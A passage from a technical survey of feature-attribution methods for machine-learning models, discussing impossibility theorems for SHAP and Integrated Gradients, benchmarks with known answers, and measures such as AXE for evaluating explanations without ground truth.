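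They argue that for other models, Shapley values can be as uninformative as the equal split. If a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, every feature gets 1/d of the output, whatever the features' values. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, the product is 10 and each feature scores 5. Equal scores make sense if the question is which features are necessary for the output, since replacing either with its average of zero makes the product zero. But they don't help someone who wants to know where a small change would have the most effect. Raising x₁ by 1 adds 10 to the output, while raising x₂ by 1 adds only 1.

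Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem replaces additivity with the requirement that a feature's score must not fall if its contributions grow or stay the same. This also rules out the equal split, under which a feature's share can fall just because another feature contributes less. The requirement is easier to defend than additivity, but it still assumes that a score should depend on contributions to every possible set of features, including sets that the person receiving the explanation doesn't care about.

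In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) consider only one of the Shapley axioms essential, because the axioms leave the choice of v open. That axiom is efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the quantity under study. Many rules besides Shapley values satisfy it. For example, we can assign any probabilities to the orders of the features and use them to average each feature's contributions. The scores always have the same total, and Shapley values are the special case in which all orders are equally likely.

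This freedom offers another way to resolve the conflict with sufficiency. In the van example, if x₁ always enters first, it scores 1/4 and x₂ scores 0. The same order gives the regression tree's relevant feature 1/4 and its irrelevant one 0. Once a set of features guarantees the exact output, adding more features cannot change v. If we use only orders that begin with a minimal sufficient set, every irrelevant feature therefore scores zero, and the scores still add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. The conflict thus depends partly on weighting all orders equally, including those in which irrelevant features enter early, although Létoffé and colleagues attribute it solely to the value function.

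An example from Il Idrissi and colleagues suggests that a different way of dividing the total can correct a badly chosen value function, although they claim that none can. In the example, a model adds x₁ and x₂, which are independent, and ignores x₃, which has a correlation of ρ with x₁. Shapley values give x₃ a share of ρ²/4 of the output's variance. An alternative called proportional marginal effects, applied to the same value function, gives x₁ and x₂ half each and x₃ nothing.

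## What attributions provably cannot tell a user

Efficiency, the one Shapley axiom that Il Idrissi and colleagues consider essential, requires the scores to add up to the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. Users often want to know something else, such as whether a higher income would improve their chance of a loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot reliably answer such questions.

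### Opposite models with the same score

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, x, scaled from 0 to 1, and the reference distribution is uniform over that range. The model could return x, so that its output rises with income, or 1 − x, so that its output falls as income rises. Both models return 1/2 for an applicant with an income of 1/2, and both have an average output of 1/2.

Completeness, also called efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Income is the only feature here, so its score must be 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 under both models, although their slopes are +1 and −1. Income would also score zero under a model that ignored it and always returned 1/2.

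The second condition in the theorem is linearity. Write μ for the reference distribution and φⱼ(f, μ, x) for the score of feature j. Then a method is

$$\text{complete if}\quad \sum_j\phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)],$$

$$\text{linear if}\quad f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)\ \Longrightarrow\ \phi_j(f,\mu,x)=\phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j).$$

Linearity in this sense concerns only models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. In such a model, a feature must get the score it would have if its own contribution were the whole model. (Shapley's linearity axiom is about adding value functions.) Together the two conditions fix every score in an additive model:

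$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E[f_j(X_j)].$$

SHAP with the marginal formula satisfies both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough.

### A user's question as a hypothesis test

A user has the scores for her input x and wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves by up to δ and the other features stay the same. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Let F₀ be the set of models that fit the first hypothesis and F₁ the set that fits the second. A test h takes the list of scores and returns the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Its quality is measured by

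$$\text{Spec}=\inf_{f\in F_0}\,[1-h(\phi(f))],\qquad \text{Sens}=\inf_{f\in F_1}\,h(\phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false, each for the model on which the test does worst. A user who ignores the scores and rejects with probability τ has specificity 1 − τ and sensitivity τ, which sum to 1.

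The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the reference distribution sometimes supplies values more than δ away from it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain the functions that follow either hypothesis within δ of the present value and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, beyond it.

ReLU networks can represent any piecewise linear function, so networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption for simple hypotheses like these.

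Now fix an input, a feature, a distance δ, a reference distribution and two behaviours g₀ and g₁ on the interval from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. Let F₀ contain the models that follow g₀ on this interval when only feature j changes, and F₁ those that follow g₁. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method and every test h,

$$\text{Spec}\le 1-\text{Sens}.$$

No test based on the scores has a better worst case than guessing.

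### How the proof works

In the proof, we keep the model fixed near the input and change it further away to give the score any value we like. In the income example with δ = 0.1, we keep the rising model x up to an income of 0.6 and add b(x − 0.6) above that. This changes the average output by 0.08b and leaves the applicant's prediction at 1/2, so her score becomes −0.08b. The same addition to the falling model 1 − x has the same effect. With b = −2.5, income scores +0.2 under both models, although one rises and the other falls between 0.4 and 0.6.

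If the form has other fields, we can choose both models so that their outputs don't depend on them. Those fields then score zero, so the two lists of scores are identical and the test must reject with the same probability for both models. If that probability is h, the test's specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity is at most h, which proves the theorem.

Any short summary of a complicated model will be the same for some pairs of models. The theorem adds that, for a complete and linear method, two models with the same attributions can always be found that differ in exactly the respect the user asked about. Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem showed only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, which might be one nobody cares about.

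Adding specificity to worst-case sensitivity is a harsh measure of success because it can rate an informative test no higher than a useless one. Suppose a test for whether the model uses favourite colour at all returns "yes" whenever the attribution score is not exactly zero. Under the functional null axiom, a "yes" proves that the model uses favourite colour, but a "no" doesn't prove that the model ignores it. The test therefore has a specificity of 1 and a worst-case sensitivity of 0. These add up to 1, the same total as for a test that always returns "no".

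### Recourse and spurious features

Algorithmic recourse means finding out what a person could change to get a better decision. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the simplest version, in which the user asks whether the average output is higher just above a feature's current value or just below it. The functions xⱼ and −xⱼ give opposite answers and are both piecewise linear, so the theorem applies. A positive score for income therefore does not establish that earning slightly more would improve the decision.

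A spurious feature is a feature the model should ignore, such as the time stamp on the X-ray images. Here the two hypotheses are that the output stays constant as the feature changes, and that it moves by at least ε. The theorem applies again, so a user cannot infer from a score of zero that the stamp has no effect, or from a large score that altering the stamp slightly would change this prediction.

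Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results. The criticism is sound, but their theorem doesn't quite support it, because the proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. If a yes-or-no feature is the only one in the model, the sign of its complete score reveals its effect. The real danger in reading a small Shapley value as "no effect" is that, with several such features, effects can cancel, as they do for the two switches of the lamp.

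For an additive model, a complete and linear score correctly measures how much higher the output is, on average, with the person's own value than with a value drawn from the reference distribution. Replacing the applicant's income of 1/2 with a random one makes no difference on average, whether the model's output rises or falls with income. Zero is therefore the right score for someone who wants to know why her prediction differs from the average, and it is an error only if someone uses it to decide whether to earn more, which is a different question.

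### Simple models

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the sign of a score is misleading for a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1 the score and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these models, provided the average of Xⁿ in the reference distribution is between 1/2 and 1.

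The proof omits the average of X from the score, so the result holds when that average is zero but not in general. When n = 2 and the reference is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. If the reference is always 0.8, the average of X² is still 0.64, but the score is 0.36a − 0.2 and the signs differ only 2% of the time. So even for a simple model, the score's sign may not match the slope's, and how often they differ can depend heavily on the choice of reference.

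### Experiments with trained networks

The experiments used five tabular data sets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image data sets. For each, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks and explained their predictions for 20 test cases. To find the true answers, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. In the recourse task, if a feature's score was above a threshold, they predicted that increasing the feature would raise the output. In the spurious-feature task, they predicted that the output was sensitive to a feature if the absolute value of the feature's score was above a threshold.

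SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Saliency, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds continuous noise did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks for tabular data are simpler, so slopes better predict their behaviour over a moderate distance.

The recourse results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they look, because the test would fail even on a linear model. If the output is 2 × income, the score is 2 × (income − average income). Everyone with a below-average income gets a negative score, although a higher income would help them. When about half the values are below average, the sign of the score is right about half the time. A user could recover the slope exactly by dividing the score by the distance from the average. The theorem allows for tests that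 do this, but the experiment did not include one.

This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean. No value is below the minimum, so for a linear model the sign is always right. The experiment is still a fair warning, since people do read the sign this way. The spurious-feature results are harder to dismiss, because for a linear model the size of a score tends to grow with the slope.

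### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can answer these questions without an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the most basic method, which is to sample random inputs near x and check whether the output changes. The method requires a limit L on how fast the output can change. If the output at some point differs by ε from the output at x, then it also differs at every point closer than ε/L to that point, so the samples have a region of known size to hit.

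Suppose L is 1 and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when one feature increases by up to 0.05. Three evenly spaced inputs are enough, because every point in the range is within 0.0084 of one of them.

The number of inputs a user must test grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing roughly 20,000 random inputs would detect an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. This assumes that the region where the output changes lies entirely within the range searched. If the effect peaks at a corner of the range, only 1/1,024 of that region lies inside, and random search needs about 22 million inputs. A regular grid with three values per pixel avoids this problem, because its 59,049 inputs always detect an effect of this size. Another theorem in the paper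 implies that no method of choosing inputs could guarantee 90% detection with fewer than about 920.

Engineers can do this for a few features, but an applicant usually cannot run the lender's model. She may have to rely on an outside auditor, or on other applicants who share their decisions and explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who pool such information and check it for consistency, and proves upper and lower bounds on how much they need.

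### Which methods escape

The proof uses only the scores of additive models, so violating completeness on other models doesn't exempt a method from the theorem. Banzhaf values added up to 5/4 in the loan example, where completeness requires 1. But for an additive model, each feature's Banzhaf value equals its contribution minus that contribution's average, as its Shapley value does, so the theorem's conclusion still follows. The same is true of Occlusion.

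Bilodeau and colleagues leave the analysis of SHAP with the conditional formula to later work, though they expect a similar result. The existing proof already covers independent features, because the conditional and marginal formulas agree in that case.

Saliency avoids this limit because it depends only on the model's behaviour near the input. It gives +1 for x and −1 for 1 − x. Bilodeau and colleagues claim that, for small enough δ, the slope always distinguishes models whose output moves by more than εδ from models whose output moves by at most half as much. This is true of any single model, but in their proposition δ is fixed first, and the claim must then hold for every model in the class. It fails for the functions 0 and (2ε/δ)t², which both have a slope of zero at t = 0, although the second reaches 2εδ at t = δ.

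The claim holds if curvature is limited. If the slope changes by at most M per unit, and δ is at most ε/(2M), then a slope above 3ε/4 in absolute value identifies the sensitive models without error. This limit would not help a complete score, because x and 1 − x are straight lines and already satisfy it.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness but keep linearity in its usual sense, under which the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. Dropping completeness is not enough by itself to distinguish the two income models. Their partial dependence score is 1/2 for both, because with one feature it equals the prediction. But their framework also allows negative weights on the model's outputs, which permits the score f(0.6) − f(0.4). This score is +0.2 for the rising model and −0.2 for the falling one.

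*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives an even clearer example of a method that the theorem does not cover but that still fails to answer the question. The method, designed for language models, learns scores that determine which parts of a model to keep when only a fixed number may stay. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to all of them has no effect and their sum is arbitrary. The paper proves that the method is neither complete nor linear. With only one part to score, however, there is nothing to compare it with, so its score stays at its starting value of zero whether the model is x or 1 − x.

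### Whether simpler models help

Knowing in advance that the model is simple can also avoid this limit, because the richness assumption then no longer holds. For a linear model, dividing a complete score by the feature's value minus its average gives the slope, except when that difference is zero, as it is for the applicant with an income of 1/2.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examine how simple a model must be for an explanation of it to be informative. They start with the models the user considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction. From these, they keep only the models that would also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, meaning that the best-fitting models in the set fit random labels less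 well on average. The table shows some of their results.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | All differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1 | Functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate |
| SHAP, marginal | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchors with a precision below 1 | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
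| Anchors with a precision of 1 | – | Decision trees of any depth |

The result for slopes is consistent with the repair above, which needed a limit on curvature. A perfect anchor is informative even for very deep trees because it guarantees the decision throughout a region instead of describing it at one point. An explainer can similarly make slopes informative by certifying a limit on how much they vary within a stated distance of the input. This works for functions that have bounded slopes but no general limit on curvature.

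SHAP also fails to be informative for additive models built from deep trees, even though it reports exactly how much each feature's contribution differs from its average. Günther and colleagues conclude that users cannot deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable, and doubt that such explanations are suitable under the European Union's AI Act. This conclusion goes too far, because a prediction minus the sum of its SHAP scores is the model's average output, which for a lender is the overall approval rate. That average counts as no information in their analysis only because a deep enough tree can fit any finite sample and still have almost any average.

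Conversely, an informative explanation can still fail to answer the user's question. Suppose one shallow tree divides incomes into three equally common bands and returns 0, 1/2 and 1 for low, middle and high incomes, while another returns 1, 1/2 and 0 for the same bands. SHAP is informative for trees of this depth, but it gives an applicant in the middle band a score of zero for both, so the applicant cannot tell from the score whether moving to the high band would raise or lower the output.

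### One person, a whole data set, and the world behind it

People also use attributions to draw conclusions about data sets, for example by averaging the scores of many predictions. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) find a conflict between scores for single cases and scores for all the data, and another between scores for a model and scores for the world the data describe.

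The first conflict is between five requirements:

- Value consistency: the value of a set of features for the whole data set is the average of its values for the individual cases.
- Importance consistency: a feature's score for the whole data set is the average of its scores for the individual cases.
- Marginal contribution: a feature scores at least as much as it adds to all the other features together.
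- Elimination: removing other features from the data never raises a feature's score.
- Minimalism: no scores that satisfy marginal contribution and elimination are lower.

Only one formula, MCI, satisfies the last three requirements. It scores a feature by the most it adds to any set of the other features, and is meant to keep duplicate features from lowering each other's scores. Shapley values split credit equally between two identical features, so deleting one doubles the other's score, which the elimination requirement forbids. MCI gives each feature full credit even when both are present.

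But the set to which a feature contributes most can differ from person to person. The next table uses an example from Harel and colleagues, with some arithmetic errors corrected.

| Features known | Value for Ann | Value for Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

For Ann, the first feature adds 0 alone and 1 after the second feature. For Ben, it adds 1 alone and 0 after the second. MCI takes a feature's largest contribution, so the first feature scores 1 for both people. When their values are averaged, the feature adds 0.5 in either position, so its MCI score for the whole data set is 0.5, not 1. Shapley values avoid this problem because they average contributions. The first feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 for Ann, for Ben and for the data set. Giving up elimination therefore makes it possible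 to have scores that add up across people.

The second conflict arises from only three requirements. If a model predicts the outcome perfectly, its scores must equal the scores for the data (data–model consistency). A feature that the model ignores must score zero (the dummy property). If a set of features has any value, at least one of them must have a non-zero score (triviality).

Suppose that income and savings always go together in the lender's records, and that people with both always repay while people with neither never do. One model uses only income and another uses only savings. Both predict repayment perfectly, so the scores for the data must match the scores for both models. Savings scores zero for the first model and income scores zero for the second, so both features must score zero for the data. By triviality, neither feature has any value, even though either one alone predicts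 repayment perfectly.

SHAP does not always satisfy triviality, although Harel and colleagues present it as a property of SHAP. The lamp's two switches both had Shapley values of zero, even though keeping either one alone changes the output. The argument can use completeness instead, since scores of zero would mean that the features together explain nothing.

Which requirement to give up depends on what the scores are for. SHAP with the marginal formula keeps the dummy property and gives all the credit to the field the model uses, so its scores can't also describe the data. The conditional formula gives income and savings half the credit each under both models, which fits the data but credits a field the model doesn't use.

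*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends this kind of argument to rankings. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Again, equally good models can rely on different features. A faithful ranking puts income first for one of the lender's models and savings first for the other. If the lender retrains and gets the other model, the ranking reverses, although no applicant in the records gets a different decision. A single ranking can be faithful to both models only if it leaves income and savings unordered.

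## Checking explanations with and without a known answer

If the lender's records cannot show whether a model uses income or savings, they cannot show which attribution is right. Researchers can test attribution methods by building a case in which they know what the model uses and comparing the attribution scores with that answer. Without a known answer, they can measure how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs.

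### Three tests that mislead

A common check compares an attribution with features that people have marked as relevant. This tests the model and the explanation together. If a heat map misses the tumour that a radiologist has outlined, either the map is wrong or the model relies on something else, such as the time stamp, and we cannot tell which from the outline. Zhou and colleagues point out that a text classifier can be accurate by using grammatical quirks that no annotator would mark, so a correct attribution could differ from every annotator's marks.

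Another check removes the highest-scoring features one after another and records how far the prediction moves. It fails when either of two active inputs is enough for the prediction, as in an OR function, because whichever is removed first seems useless. For example, a model might approve an applicant who has both savings and a guarantor, when either would be enough. If the attribution ranks her savings higher, removing them changes nothing, and removing the guarantor then leads to a refusal. Reversing the ranking makes the guarantor seem useless and the savings decisive, even though the model is the same.

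Some researchers instead delete a feature from the data, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy falls. If the original model used only income and the retrained one is just as accurate using savings, the test would wrongly reject an attribution that gave all the credit to income.

### Making a model need the planted feature

An accurate model and an obvious clue in the data are not enough to establish the correct attribution. An earlier study trained a network to tell dogs from birds in images whose backgrounds matched the labels perfectly. Because the network did well on backgrounds alone, the study took the background to be the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone, so its accuracy did not show which of the two it relied on.

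Their own design removes the alternative:

1. Keep each training label with probability r and flip it otherwise. Without a new clue, no classifier can now have an expected accuracy above r or 1 − r, whichever is larger.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to the inputs according to their new labels.
3. Train a model, and use it for testing only if its accuracy is well above that limit.

With r = 1/2, the original picture contains no information about the label. A model that ignores the artefact then has less than a one in 10⁴³ chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images, so a model that reaches it must use the artefact.

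A model can also use the absence of an artefact to classify an image. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept scores anywhere an artefact for any class could appear. Earlier tests often counted only the area for the predicted class, so they could reject a correct map.

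In one study, researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with one of five artefacts: a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, noise or a watermark. For the roughly 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the area of the artefact. None of the five methods tested (SHAP, saliency, SmoothGrad, LIME and Grad-CAM) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the artefact area covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its attribution there, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. Most methods were also better at showing that a watermark was present than that one was missing.

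Part of the shortfall may not be an error. A network may compare a patch with its surroundings to tell whether the patch is brighter than it should be, much as the clinic's model uses age to interpret the marker. The surrounding pixels are then suppressors. High accuracy proves that the network uses the patch, but not that it uses nothing else. The test counts attribution to the surrounding pixels as a mistake even if the network uses them, although a definition based on functional dependence would count it as correct.

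The correct answer is also less clear when the original picture helps predict the label. With r = 0.8, a network could use both the bird and the artefact, so Zhou and colleagues had to define how much credit each deserves. They used Shapley values of accuracy, which for a perfect classifier give the artefact a share of at least 1.5 − r (70% here). As r rose, SHAP's scores for watermarks fell, as this rule suggests they should, but its scores for the other artefacts did not.

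One experiment on text used beer reviews with random labels. Every "a", "an" and "the" became "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. A network with attention reached over 97% accuracy, so it had to use the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%. The attention weights apply to internal states that already mix each word with its neighbours, so attention to "beer" may pick up the "the" in front of it. This could explain the low figure, but it also means that the weights cannot be treated as scores for words.

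Rationale models, which select a few words and pass only those to a classifier, did better. With the same reviews, their choice of articles was close to the best possible, whether they had to select few words or many. The one exception was a model that had to select the fewest words, which tended to pick the first few words of each review, though these still included some articles. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were all replaced with one randomly chosen word. The models then often selected useless articles as well, especially a version trained by reinforcement learning. These results date from 2021 and apply to the networks of that time, but the design would work with any model that can learn the artefact.

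### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that designing the data does not determine what a trained network learns. They trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Treating both objects as the correct answer would have penalised an accurate attribution for omitting the central one. This objection does not affect Zhou and colleagues' image test, which only requires the scores to fall somewhere inside the area of the artefact.

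Their solution was to write the network themselves. The main one receives an image with coloured patches on a plain background and reports which patch colour covers the most pixels. It is built from rectified linear units, which return the larger of their input and zero, as in ordinary networks. Writing [z]₊ for that operation, they define

$$u_i(x)=\bigl[\,[x-i]_+-[x-i-1]_+\bigr]_+ .$$

For whole numbers, uᵢ(x) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so u₁₂₆(x) − u₁₂₇(x) is a detector that gives 1 only when x is 127. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. Adding one detector for each and subtracting 2 gives 1 only if all three numbers match the target colour. Later layers count the matching pixels and turn the counts into class scores. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

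The answer key gives +1 to pixels of the colour being explained, −1 to pixels of the other patch colours and 0 to the background. Zhang and colleagues combine precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully it covers them) into an F₁ score, with a pass mark of 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | Passes if signs do not count, but fails for positive or negative pixels alone |
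| LIME | Passes or fails depending on which program divides the image into patches |
| Integrated Gradients and Occlusion | Pass with the background colour as the reference, but fail with black |
| Grad-CAM, and two methods that search for a mask | Pass for positive pixels, the only ones they are designed to find |

Integrated Gradients fails in the third row because it uses black as the reference and the key does not. The background is a dark grey, (20, 20, 20), which most people could hardly distinguish from black. But Zhang and colleagues gave the network extra channels that respond to any colour it was not built for, including black, to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. Replacing the background with black can therefore change the output, so a non-zero score for the background is correct when black is the reference.

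The values of −1 are also a convention. Suppose an image has three pixels of the target colour, two of a second colour and one of a third, and the network turns these counts into probabilities with the usual softmax formula. The target colour then has a probability of 0.67. The key gives the same value to pixels of the second and third colours, although removing one pixel of the second colour raises this probability to 0.79 and removing the only pixel of the third raises it to just 0.71.

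The hand-built network can also be used to check the measures that evaluate attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods by how well they matched the known answer and by two popular measures, Insertion and Deletion, which add or remove pixels in order of their scores and track the output. Without the extra channels, the correlations with the known-answer ranking were 0.42 for Insertion and 0.61 for Deletion. With the extra channels, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47. A large change in output may only mean that the altered image was unfamiliar to the network.

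If a method fails on this network, the claim that it works on every network of this kind is false. Passing shows much less, because a trained network may behave quite differently from one that counts coloured pixels, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Measuring the answer on a trained model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, let the model learn whatever it learns and measure the answer afterwards. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds assembled from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The correct score for a part is the fall in the model's output when that part disappears:

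$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\ \text{without part}\ j).$$

The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is familiar to the model. The model does not have to be accurate, because the key describes the rule it has learned, even if that rule is wrong. This is an advantage over planted artefacts, which give a known answer only if the model performs well.

They extended the method to three kinds of data. The first is black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. The second is a series of numbers for each silhouette, giving the distance from its centre to successive points on its outline. The third is tabular data with three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, where "removing" a feature means lowering it by one step. To compare an attribution with the key, they convert both to shares of a total and add up the smaller share for each feature, so perfect agreement gives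 1. The table shows the average agreement for the nine methods, not all of which suit every kind of data.

| Method | Silhouettes | Series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, without sign | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE, which hides random parts of the input | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
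| LORE, which is based on local decision rules | – | – | 0.78 |
| T-SHAP, Shapley values for stretches of time (two versions) | – | 0.39 and 0.42 | – |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that different families of methods suit different kinds of data, which they see as support for the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues. But the answer key also changed with the data. For the tabular data, the key came from lowering a feature by 0.01, which changes the output by about 0.01 times the slope. Saliency is based on that slope, so it was almost certain to score best there.

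For the model 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.2, 0.8), reducing the first feature by one step of 0.01 lowers the output by 0.02, and reducing the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.01, so the key assigns shares of 2/3 and 1/3. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives scores of 0.4 and 0.8, or shares of 1/3 and 2/3. These scores correctly divide the output of 1.2 between the features, but their agreement with the key is only 2/3, about what Integrated Gradients achieved in the experiment.

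Removing whole parts raises the same problem as the OR function. If the model can recognise a bird by either its beak or its tail, removing only one has no effect, so the key scores both as zero. In the loan example, the key would be 1 for income and 0 for savings and the guarantor. Occlusion would match it perfectly by construction, while the Shapley values of 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12 would have an agreement of 0.73 with it. The experiment therefore measures how closely each method reproduces the effect of one intervention.

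Even when the known answer is fixed, the ranking of methods depends on how researchers compare their scores with it. LIME had the lowest agreement on the silhouettes, but it was the best of the six methods at separating relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, scoring 0.93 on a scale where chance gives 0.5. The gradient methods, which had the highest agreement, scored between 0.50 and 0.56. LIME had divided the images into patches that followed the bird's outline, so it could locate the bird without identifying which parts mattered.

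### Predicting the model from its neighbours

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a measure called AXE that needs no answer key. They hold that a good attribution picks out the features that best predict the model's output, and that any measure of quality should respect three principles:

- Local contextualisation: the measure should not always favour the same explanation for every case.
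- Model relativism: it should not always favour the same explanation for every model.
- On-manifold evaluation: it should depend only on how the model treats realistic cases, so changes in the model's output for unrealistic inputs should leave it unaffected.

Model relativism excludes human annotations, which stay the same whichever model is under study. Local contextualisation excludes the practice, in earlier benchmarks, of using a linear model's coefficients as the answer for every case. This second exclusion is too strict, because a linear model's slopes are the same everywhere, so a user who wants to know how fast the output changes should get the same answer for every case.

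The third principle excludes measures that alter inputs and record the change in output. Rawal and colleagues note that these measures favour attribution methods that alter inputs in the same way, which is consistent with what Han and colleagues found in their tests. The results also depend on the size of the alteration. If a model's output switches at x₁ = 0 and a case has x₁ = 2, changes to x₁ of less than 2 have no effect, so x₁ looks irrelevant even if it is the only feature the model uses.

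AXE works as follows:

1. For each case, take the n features with the largest absolute scores.
2. Looking only at these features, find the k most similar cases in the data.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Report the share of cases for which this prediction is correct.

Users can avoid choosing n by repeating the calculation for every possible n and combining the results. The procedure as printed allows a case to count as its own neighbour. With k = 1 and no ties, every explanation would then get a perfect score, so an implementation has to exclude the case itself.

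In one example, Rawal and colleagues used four features and five neighbours to score explanations for a patient whom a network classified as diabetic. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. Each score is the fraction of the five neighbours with the same prediction. A change in one neighbour's prediction would shift a score by 0.2, so one patient is weak evidence for preferring SHAP.

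AXE also uses only the order of the scores' absolute sizes. The lists (0.7, 0.3) and (0.99, 0.01) always get the same result, although Rawal and colleagues criticise rival measures for failing to distinguish such lists. AXE therefore can't help a reader judge whether the second feature matters nearly as much as the first.

### Explanations made to hide unfairness

A lender can design a model so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of it. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, so the model can discriminate against real applicants and switch to a rule based on a harmless feature, known as a foil, when an input looks artificial. The explanations then highlight the foil.

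Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from data on credit and criminal justice. They wrote the explanations by hand, ranking either the protected feature or a foil first. A measure passes a test if it scores the truthful explanations higher than those that rank a foil first. AXE passed all ten tests. A measure that gives better scores when altering the top-ranked feature changes the output more failed three. Another that gives better scores when altering the other features changes the output less failed seven.

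AXE succeeds because it uses only real records, and the model does discriminate on those. The truthful explanations scored between 0.96 and 1.00, while the foils scored between 0.68 and 0.77. The foils' scores are far from zero because always guessing the more common decision is often right. If 75% of applicants get the same decision, that guess scores 0.75. An auditor who sees only the lender's explanation and its score of 0.76 therefore cannot tell that the explanation is false. She also has to think of testing the protected feature.

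A more careful lender could still deceive the auditor. Suppose the model uses race, and each postcode in the records contains applicants of only one race. The neighbours that AXE finds by postcode then have the same race as the applicant and get the same decision, so an explanation that names postcode gets as good a score as one that names race. On-manifold evaluation makes this unavoidable because it excludes artificial inputs, such as an applicant with a different race and the same postcode. This prevents the model's behaviour on those inputs from misleading the auditor, but they are the inputs that would show which feature the model uses.

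### Turning an explanation into a predictor

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. They turn each explanation into a formula that adds up one curve per feature,

$$g(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j c_j(x_j),$$

and measure how well it reproduces the model's outputs on data that played no part in the explanation. The only number they fit is the constant α₀. The result is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the model's outputs. A perfect copy scores 1, and a formula that always returns the average scores 0.

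Partial dependence already consists of curves. SHAP and LIME give separate scores for each case, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the explained cases into 20 groups by a feature's value and use each group's average score as a point on that feature's curve. LIME returns slopes, which they first multiply by the feature's distance from its average.

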